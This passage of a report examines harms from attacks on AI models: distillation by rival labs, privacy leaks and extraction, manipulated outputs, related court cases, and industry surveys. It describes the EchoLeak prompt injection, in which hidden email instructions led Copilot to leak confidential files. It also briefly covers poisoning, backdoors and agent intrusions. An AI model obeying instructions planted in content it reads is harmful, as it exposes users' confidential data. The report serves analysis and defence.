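Open-weight models are cheaper than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that an open model scoring two points below Claude Fable 5 on a combined index is listed at 30 per cent of the price. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models" and that 98 per cent of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of 1 or 2 per cent. Mozilla's comparison implies that the closed model costs a little over three times as much per token, rather than the 10 to 20 times Graylin mentions, although a customer's bill also depends on how many tokens each model uses for a task.

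Copying is only one possible reason for a low price. A smaller model costs less to run, and a new company may accept low profits to win customers. When the parameters are public, any hosting company can sell access without having to recover the cost of training. If Moonshot had built Kimi K3 without using Claude and published it on the same day, Anthropic would have faced the same competition at about the same price.

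Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly when it accused Alibaba in June. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, called the growth rate "incredible" but questioned how long it would last (Osmonbekov, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026). This growth makes it unlikely that copying had yet severely damaged sales, though revenue might have grown faster without it. Interconnects suggests that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A developer can therefore lose customers for older abilities and still grow.

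Investors have offered opinions but no measurements. Osmonbekov asked Ritter and Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data company, how the June accusation might affect Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which could value the company at $1 trillion. Ritter thought it could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that doubts about future profits would matter more. Rolfes thought a copy might confirm the value of the original, and compared Claude to a new car and its imitators to used ones. Rolfes also said American companies did not yet trust Chinese models.

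Share prices are not much more informative. The stock market reacted strongly to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so investors' estimates of the copied company's losses could not be inferred from its share price. Investors were also reacting at once to a capable new competitor, an apparently cheaper way to train a model, and a suspicion of copying. Cheaper training would reduce expected demand for chips, but the suspicion of copying would partly reverse that, since a laboratory that relies on copying still needs someone else to train the original at full cost. Spending on data centres kept rising in any case.

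Some of what closed developers lose to copying goes to their customers and to other American companies. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. If one of these models contains abilities copied from Claude, part of what Anthropic loses is money that another American firm saves.

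Anthropic's sales records could narrow the range of possible losses. Anthropic says MiniMax mainly collected Claude's answers about coding and the use of software tools. If copying reduced Anthropic's sales, customers who bought Claude for those tasks should have left at a higher rate after MiniMax released its next model than customers who bought it for other tasks, such as translation. But MiniMax's engineers were presumably also working on the model's coding ability without Claude's help, and customers who left because of that work would look the same in the records.

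## Incidents and legal decisions

Finding out whether attacks on models have harmed patients, customers or bystanders requires incident records, company disclosures and court cases, because sales records can show at most what happened to the developer.

### Known victims outside research

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which gathers mostly news reports of harm involving AI. MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that mixes real cases with exercises by security researchers. Neither can show how often attacks happen, because both include only events that somebody noticed and wrote about.

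There seems to be no publicly documented case outside research of an attacker using model inversion or membership inference to harm an identifiable person. For training-data extraction, the nearest case is Lee Luda, a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab released in December 2020. It was based on the private messages of about 600,000 people who had used the company's dating-advice apps. Users soon saw real names and addresses in its replies, and Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. However, the details appeared in ordinary chats, without an attack, and they leaked from a database of about 100 million real sentences from which the chatbot chose its replies, rather than from a model's parameters.

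Adversarial inputs have clearer victims if the term covers forged documents. ATLAS describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. He got past the identity-checking service ID.me by combining stolen identities with fake driving licences that showed his own face. The people whose identities he used were identifiable victims. The face recognition worked correctly, because his face matched the photo on the licence. A count of incidents that includes such frauds will be much higher than one limited to images altered to confuse a network.

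The best-documented prompt-injection case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has no known victims. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering an unrelated question, it could pass confidential material from the employee's files to the outsider, even if the employee had never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

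### Ordinary leaks

Companies that run AI services have exposed far more personal data through familiar security failures. The table lists five cases. The security company Group-IB reported the stolen passwords. Wiz, another security company, reported the open database, and Forbes magazine reported the searchable conversations.

| Case | Cause | What outsiders could see or use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT accounts, 2022–23 | Malware on users' computers | Login details from more than 100,000 devices |
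| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Software fault | Titles of other users' conversations |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database without a password | More than a million log entries, including chats and access keys |
| Grok, August 2025 | Shared links that search engines indexed | More than 370,000 conversations |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Flaws in purchased business software | Some customers' contact and account details |

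These figures measure exposure rather than harm. Wiz found DeepSeek's database open and told the company, but that discovery does not show whether a criminal had found it earlier. The ChatGPT fault affected about 440 users in Italy, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* (Gupta, 2024). A conversation's title may reveal a diagnosis or nothing at all.

In the 2026 intrusion at Anthropic, AI was only the intruder's tool. The security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Tangermann (2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*), the agents exploited weaknesses in software that Anthropic used to run its business.

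Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not obtained model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, but neither suggests that anyone got the customers' details by questioning a model.

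A thief who wants personal data has good reason to prefer an open database, which provides exact records and the names they belong to within minutes. In the Enron experiment, most of the email addresses that the models produced were invented. Extraction makes more sense when the original data is out of reach, for example because a company has deleted or redacted it. This is probably one reason, among others, why reports of extraction are so rare.

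### Why an attack can stay unreported

Ordinary data breaches become public partly because the law requires companies to report them. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But a company can report only the breaches it knows about. When an intruder copies a database, the system may record an unfamiliar login or an unusually large transfer. If a data broker instead carries out a privacy attack by sending one patient's record to a hospital's risk-scoring model, the log shows only a normal query and answer.

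The patient is even less likely to find out. She may not know that the company trained a model on her record, and nobody tells her that someone has inferred her diagnosis. If an insurer that bought the broker's list then refuses to cover her, she will probably blame her age or assume that her clinic disclosed the diagnosis.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the absence of reports is as evidence. Suppose each successful attack has a 1 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that n attacks all stay hidden is then

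0.99^n

If each successful attack independently had a one in 100 chance of being discovered, the chance that none would be discovered would be 37 per cent for 100 attacks and 5 per cent for 300. Having no known cases would therefore be reasonable evidence that there had been fewer than 300 successful attacks, but hardly any evidence that there had been fewer than 100. If the chance of discovery were one in 1,000, having no known cases would be compatible with ten times as many attacks. Nobody knows the real chance, and it must differ from attack to attack.

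Keeping better records would help investigators, but ordinary intruders also steal stored conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain their data, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Monitoring can catch a suspicious pattern as it happens, but if researchers later discover a new kind of extraction, nobody can search deleted conversations for earlier uses of it.

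### When a model counts as anonymous

European regulators disagreed about whether a large language model contains personal data, which partly determines whether extracting a phone number from one is a personal data breach. In July 2024 the data protection commissioner in Hamburg argued that a model holds only fragments of words and the statistical links between them, so storing one does not count as processing personal data. Two months later the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a common position.

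The answer was the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board rejected any general rule that trained models are anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters and someone may be able to get it out. A national authority should treat a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every data subject:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
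- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the time and money an attack would take, the other information an attacker might hold and developments in technology. A model on the open internet needs more resistance to attack than a model that only a company's staff can reach. The developer must also allow for the model leaking accidentally, so a model that reveals nothing through its interface could still fail because of what a thief could do with its parameters.

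Some models cannot count as anonymous because of their purpose, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. The hospital's risk score would have a much better chance of qualifying. The Board suggests comparing the amount of training data with the number of parameters, and the score's few dozen weights cannot store the charts of 50,000 patients. The company would still have to show that the broker's membership test does not work on it. It would be much harder to show that the letter summariser is anonymous, because it has billions of parameters and the letters repeat the same names.

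Extraction tests are the most direct evidence a developer can offer, but a model can pass them and still be vulnerable. Suppose the company picks 1,000 of the 50,000 patients at random, attacks their records and recovers none. By the same arithmetic as before, up to 0.3 per cent of all the patients, or 150 people, could still be vulnerable to that attack, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success 95 per cent of the time. The average is also the wrong measure when the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant for each person. Details that appear many times in the training data leak far more often than those that appear once, so the company should concentrate its tests on the patients with the most letters.

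The Board warns that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. In the face-reconstruction experiments, some defences that had looked strong proved much weaker once Smith and colleagues improved the attack. The limit set by differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the Board names it as a measure that authorities should look for. But the Board doesn't specify what value of ε would be enough, or give a number for "insignificant".

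The GDPR does not apply to a truly anonymous model. If personal data remains in the model, people keep their rights over that data, and an authority that finds the training unlawful can order the developer to delete the data or, in the worst case, the model. A hospital that buys someone else's model is expected to check for itself how the developer got the data. The rival that copied the risk score might also become responsible for any patient data that came with the copy.

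### A fine that did not survive

European enforcement has not yet tested any of this. In November 2024, six weeks before the Board adopted its opinion, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 leak, training models before identifying a legal basis for using personal data, and telling people too little about that use. It also objected to the lack of age checks and said that OpenAI had not run a public information campaign the Garante had ordered. None of the charges was about extraction. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the leak was a software fault that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

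Rome's court of first instance, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority when its work affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante could open a case. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges.

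The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for that distinction. Relying on an EDPB opinion, the judge held that an ongoing case must move to the new lead authority. The judge also noted that other national regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the *European Law Blog*, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around the launch of a product. A company could release a model from outside the EU, open an EU office once regulators begin to investigate, and have the case start again elsewhere. The court answered that competence has to be clear before anyone examines the merits, because otherwise several authorities might claim the same case or none might take it. That is a fair argument for having one regulator, but having one helps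 data subjects only if it acts. Gupta reports that the Irish authority is still examining OpenAI.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine and reports that it no longer stands. The count depends on the definition, since the Garante also fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. That case, too, was about the legal grounds for processing personal data, the information given to users, and age checks, not about what an attacker could recover.

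China's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot raises the question of whether customers could have consented to the alleged forwarding of their requests to Claude. Chinese law generally requires a person's separate consent before a company sends their personal information abroad, and a clause in the small print may not meet that requirement. Customers also could not have consented on behalf of the people in the surveillance footage.

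### What protects a developer's answers

When someone copies a model using its answers, the developer has already sold those answers or given them away, so it has to find a law that limits what the customer does with them.

**Contract law** is the most obvious basis for a lawsuit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products. In the hospital example, the rival accepted similar terms when it opened an account, so the company could sue it for breaking them. LinkedIn won on this basis against hiQ, a firm that had collected its users' profiles with the help of fake accounts. The dispute ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and SenseTime, which allegedly bought conversations from data vendors, may never have agreed to any such terms. American courts have also sometimes ruled that federal copyright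 law overrides a contract claim about copying, as one did in 2024 when X, the social media company, sued the data collector Bright Data.

**Trade-secret law** protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's parameters clearly qualify if they are on a guarded server. Its answers do not look secret if any customer can buy them, and American law expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. The developer's best argument is that using fake accounts to do this is misrepresentation, which is an improper means under the law. One precedent that helps developers is *Compulife v Newman* (2020), in which a US appeals court considered a firm that had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many quotes could amount to stealing the database behind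 them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

Copyright gives developers limited protection against model theft. It protects human expression, so American courts and the US Copyright Office refuse it for material that a machine produced without a human author. A developer therefore rarely owns a copyright in its model's answers. A student model trained on those answers also has different parameters from the original, so training it does not copy the original's file.

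Computer-misuse law punishes people who access a system without permission. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information does not break the main federal statute merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who copies a model through a working account can rely on that ruling. Someone who returns after being shut out is in a weaker position, because in 2016 an appeals court found Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Alibaba's alleged move to new accounts when Anthropic closed the old ones resembles the Power Ventures case more than normal use.

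| Law | Copying through answers | Stolen files |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong against the account holder, weak against later buyers | Strong against employees |
| Trade secrets | Uncertain | Strong |
| Copyright | Weak | Strong for code, uncertain for parameters |
| Computer misuse | Depends on how the copyist got access | Strong against intruders, less so against insiders |

No court seems to have decided how these laws apply to large-scale distillation. A judgment would also be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country where the developer sues.

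### The engineer who took files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding did not face these difficulties. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and agreed to its confidentiality rules. Between 2022 and 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of internal documents to a personal account while negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another, Zhisuan. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files described Google's AI chips, the networking between them and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. This infrastructure is used to train models, but the reports do not mention any model weights among the files.

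In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant meant to help a foreign government or knew that the theft would help one. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the seven espionage counts but upheld the other seven, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

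Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing the conviction.

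The case shows that prosecutors can win when an identifiable person in the United States takes identifiable files. But the restitution can hardly reflect the value of Google's chip designs. The collapse of the espionage charges suggests that it would be hard to convict someone of distilling a model for China's benefit. American agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying campaigns, but prosecutors would have to prove what the individual defendant knew or intended.

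### American measures against distillation

The US government has responded to distillation mostly with accusations and advice. The White House memorandum of April 2026 and a joint advisory from three agencies in September warn companies about the practice, but neither gives developers a new right to sue. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the laboratories, which suggests that the company did not think existing law was enough.

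The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, might reach further. It provides for sanctions against foreign people and companies that take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, and the government does not have to convince a jury first. The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies that had traded in secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

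In October the US government applied the act to five Chinese entities connected with Ding. They were Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related funds and partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. For MiraclePlus, whose business is investing, that could be a heavier penalty than Ding's fine.

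To use the act against a distiller, officials would have to treat answers that a company sells to the public as stolen trade secrets, and courts have not settled whether such answers qualify. The argument might be easier to make against a laboratory that used thousands of false identities than against one that bought conversations from a vendor. A broader definition of theft would also pose a greater threat to researchers and American companies that train on other models' outputs.

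### When extraction becomes evidence against the developer

The experiments that recovered whole books from commercial models suggest that an author can also use extraction to show what a developer copied.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, used simple requests to get ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs, largely word for word. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI had infringed copyright both because its models had memorised the lyrics and because ChatGPT displayed them.

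OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. The court held that a model contains lyrics if people can reliably extract them, even if it stores them only as probabilities. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover a lasting copy inside the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the users' prompts had been so simple. The court granted GEMA an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics and, in principle, damages. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal when issued and so does not settle the law, even in Germany.

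A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the training photographs, because the model did not store them. The legal claims in the two cases differed, and so did the evidence, since GEMA could show the court its members' lyrics on a screen.

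The Munich court's reasoning is close to the Board's view that personal data can remain in a model's parameters. As a result, a developer that tests its model thoroughly for memorised text, as a privacy regulator would want, may produce evidence for a copyright claim, but without the tests it cannot show that the model is anonymous.

### What each party can recover

Every party in the hospital example has some legal remedy, but the remedies vary in size and in how likely each party is to get one.

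| Party | What it can seek | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer copied through answers | Damages, an order to stop | The copyist may be abroad or outside the contract |
| Developer with stolen files | The same, and prosecution of the thief | The secret may already have spread |
| Data subject | Deletion, compensation | She has to learn of the disclosure |
| Author | An order to stop, damages | The author must show copying |
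| User | Compensation for loss or injury | The user must trace the harm to the output |

American copyright law sets minimum damages for each registered work, so authors do not have to prove they lost sales. This gives them great bargaining power. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies it had downloaded. The claims were about how the company got the books, not what its models could reproduce.

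Data subjects in Europe have nothing comparable and can claim compensation under the GDPR only for damage they actually suffered. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court accepted that merely losing control of one's data can count as damage, but suggested that €100 might be appropriate. The case concerned phone numbers that strangers had collected from Facebook. At that rate, the 50,000 heart failure patients would receive €5 million in total if every one of them found out and sued. A woman who lost her job because her employer learned her diagnosis could claim much more, but she would have to prove where the employer got it.

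Deletion helps some people more than others. A company can remove a person's record and retrain its model, and regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But such an order can't remove a copy of the model that a rival has made and hidden, or take back personal information that a data broker has already sold.

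The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give patients harmed by a manipulated output a clearer claim. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a planted letter made the summariser leave out an urgent test result and this harmed a patient, the developer could be liable for selling a product without adequate security, even though an outsider wrote the letter. The patient would still need to discover that the letter had caused the omission. The directive protects only individuals, so the insurer that overpaid because of the added diagnosis codes would have to pursue the billing contractor, whose changes are recorded in the charts.

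## Surveys and expert ratings of the three harms

Few attacks on models reach a regulator or a court, so researchers have also asked the people who build and use models which attacks worry them and whether they have experienced any.

### Microsoft's interviews in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed model developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Each organisation chose, from a list of attacks, the one that would affect it most.

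The most common choice was poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. For example, someone at a clinic could record sick patients as having recovered, which would make the hospital's risk score too low for every similar patient. Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, which was a separate item on the list.

| Attack | Organisations | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | Manipulated outputs |
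| Model stealing | 6 | Copying |
| Model inversion | 4 | Exposure of personal data |
| Backdoors | 4 | Manipulated outputs |
| Membership inference | 3 | Exposure of personal data |
| Adversarial inputs | 2 | Manipulated outputs |

Model stealing comes second in this list but last when the attacks are grouped by harm, with 16 votes for manipulated outputs, 7 for exposure of personal data and 6 for copying. The last two differ by one vote, and the votes total 29 although only 28 organisations took part.

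Kumar and colleagues also say that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, but this does not fit these figures. Even if model stealing counts as a privacy attack, as Vassilev and colleagues classify it, the total for privacy attacks is 13, compared with 14 for poisoning and backdoors.

The reasons for the choices varied. A financial company feared a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. A retailer worried that someone might work out its proprietary algorithm. A bank wanted to protect information about clients and employees but had no plan for doing so.

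Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of these attacks. One security analyst, whose main concerns were malware and targeted phishing, said the attacks looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their models. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because the list did not include prompt injection.

### Attacks feared and attacks experienced

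Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. Before naming any attack, they asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work. Respondents mentioned attacks specific to machine learning 21 times, including poisoning seven times and model stealing once. They mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times.

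Twenty-four respondents (17 per cent) said that someone or something had bypassed one of their AI systems. Based on their descriptions, the figure for attacks on models is much lower.

| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Altered or misleading inputs | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

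Two of the three cases of misleading inputs involved self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. That leaves three fairly clear attacks among 139 people. In one, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Nobody clearly described a copied model or personal data recovered from a model, although the vague answers and the data breaches could include such cases.

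The survey also asked how relevant particular attacks were, and why. The main worry about membership inference was a data breach, which 21 answers mentioned. A few respondents were concerned about their own company's position, such as its duty to comply with the GDPR. Answers about model stealing mentioned lost intellectual property eight times, a competitor's profit five times and financial loss four times. Respondents who dismissed model stealing often said that outsiders could not query their model, or that they replaced it too often for a copy to be worth much. These reasons are more useful than the ratings, because another company can check whether they apply to its own model. For example, the company that sells the hospital its risk score could not say that outsiders are unable to query its model, since any customer can.

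To check how carefully people answered, Grosse and colleagues included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Some respondents rated it highly relevant, but on average it scored lower than every real attack. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant than other respondents did, but not the invented one, so their concern was selective. These 40 were no more likely than the rest to have experienced an attack, and people who had experienced one were not significantly more worried about any of the attacks listed.

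Respondents could also report only what they had noticed. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies don't adopt defences. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. If the same was true at the companies in the 2022 survey, their staff would have missed most attempts to copy a model or extract data, because these look like ordinary queries.

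Mink and colleagues found three kinds of barrier:

- Employers gave staff little reason to learn about these attacks, and most of the available material was in research papers.
- Staff could not judge how vulnerable their own models were.
- Companies put other goals first and did not make clear who was responsible for defending a model, while the machine-learning and security teams rarely spoke to each other.

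The interviews were meant to uncover reasons, not to measure how common each one is, and the participants came from a website for freelancers.

Practitioners are more reliable when asked about something they know. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 of them who could reach their models and data. The conditions for all six attacks in the study existed in some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers could send more queries, or alter more of the training data, than companies allowed. Knowing about AI security made respondents more worried in 2022, but it did not affect these answers about access.

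### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

None of the more recent studies is a close successor to the 2022 survey. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With so few respondents, a few different answers could have changed either result.

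In a report on its security framework, Cisco (2025) found that 29 per cent of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. In 2020, 3 of 25 organisations (12 per cent) said they secured their models. The higher figure in 2025 may reflect some progress, but "AI threats" is a much broader term than model security, the companies were judging themselves, and Cisco sells security products.

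Industry interviews published in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) suggest that some companies now doubt their suppliers. One participant could not assure clients that the company's AI systems were secure because it could not confirm that its vendors were secure. In 2020, by contrast, some organisations expected their machine-learning service provider to handle security.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Four of these risks are closest to the harms discussed here.

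| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 18% | 3.6% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI | 15% | 2.4% |

Model theft has no separate category. The definition of "loss of privacy" includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, so a company worried about a copied model could appear in the same row as one worried about leaked medical records. The sample also leaves out developers that were not publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the most valuable models. Companies may also manage a risk carefully without mentioning it to investors, so these percentages are a poor measure of how worried companies are.

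### Experts and the public

The expert ratings of the 24 risks come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the risks overall. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. There was no clear relationship between the risks companies acknowledged publicly and those the experts considered severe.

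The experts rated false information among the five most severe risks. But the study cannot rank the three harms, because it used the same categories, which did not include a separate one for model theft. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, but Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

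Surveys of the public cover different questions. In the Pew Research Center's 2023 survey of American adults, *How Americans View Data Privacy*, 81 per cent of those who had heard of AI expected companies that use it to use personal information in ways people would not be comfortable with. This concern is mainly about the companies themselves, and people can hold it without knowing that outsiders can attack models through methods such as membership inference.

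On reliability, KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Fewer than half (46 per cent) were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

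Neither survey's main findings cover model copying. Developers' staff are often asked about theft, but the public rarely is. Most people would have little reason to care if a rival copied the hospital's risk score, though they might if they knew the copy could contain traces of their records.

### How RAND scores the attacks

Expert ratings can put different attacks on one scale. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, scores each type of attack by how serious its consequences are and how difficult it is to carry out.

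| Attack | Consequence | Difficulty | Losses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | High | Low–Moderate | Intellectual property, revenue, reputation, attacks prepared on the copy |
| Model manipulation, including theft of the model | High | Moderate | Intellectual property, system integrity, disruption, legal trouble |
| Input extraction | Moderate–High | Moderate–High | Private medical data, competitive advantage, reputation |

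RAND uses "input extraction" mainly to mean recovering what users send to a model. In the hospital example, that would be the charts of current patients, not the records of the 50,000 former patients whose data trained the model. The guide treats the extraction of training data as a separate attack, so comparing model theft with input extraction does not show whether RAND considers a copied model worse than leaked training data.

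The ratings also depend on how RAND defines the levels in *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026). Exposure of sensitive personal data counts as High and partial exposure as Moderate. This may explain the score for input extraction, since such attacks often recover only an approximation of the input. The criteria for High also include enabling further attacks, but not lost revenue. Model extraction's rating may therefore reflect what an attacker can do with the copy more than the developer's lost sales, although nearly all the losses that the guide lists for it fall on the developer.

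Erosion of user trust counts as Moderate. The criteria do not distinguish justified distrust from under-reliance.

A single score can also hide disagreement. The guide rates the difficulty of model extraction as Low–Moderate, but the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed widely about how difficult it is.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), by another RAND team, rates the parts of a generative AI system instead of the attacks on it. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability and rates those in the training data as the greatest overall risk. This agrees with the organisations that chose poisoning in 2020, but both results are judgements, not counts of attacks. Expert ratings may also overlap more than they seem to, because the same people can contribute to several of them. Alhajjar, for example,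 also co-wrote the Delphi study.

### Classifications that leave out the victim

Most other frameworks sort attacks without rating them. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It helps security teams work out which attacks are possible, but it does not rank the losses that patients, users and developers suffer.

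The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* uses three traditional categories of computer security: confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping a system correct) and availability (keeping it running). Manipulated outputs are integrity failures. A patient's exposed diagnosis and a company's copied model are both confidentiality failures, so these categories group two very different victims together.

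OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Its *Input threats* has separate entries for extracting sensitive data and for stealing a model, alongside prompt injection and other attacks that work through a model's inputs.

OWASP also publishes a ranked list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The 2023 edition ranked disclosure of sensitive information sixth and model theft tenth. The 2025 edition moved disclosure up to second and merged model theft into a broader entry on excessive use of a model's resources, which ranked last. These low rankings for model theft contrast with RAND's High rating for model extraction. The difference makes sense because OWASP's list is meant for people who build applications, many of whom rent someone else's model and have none of their own to lose.

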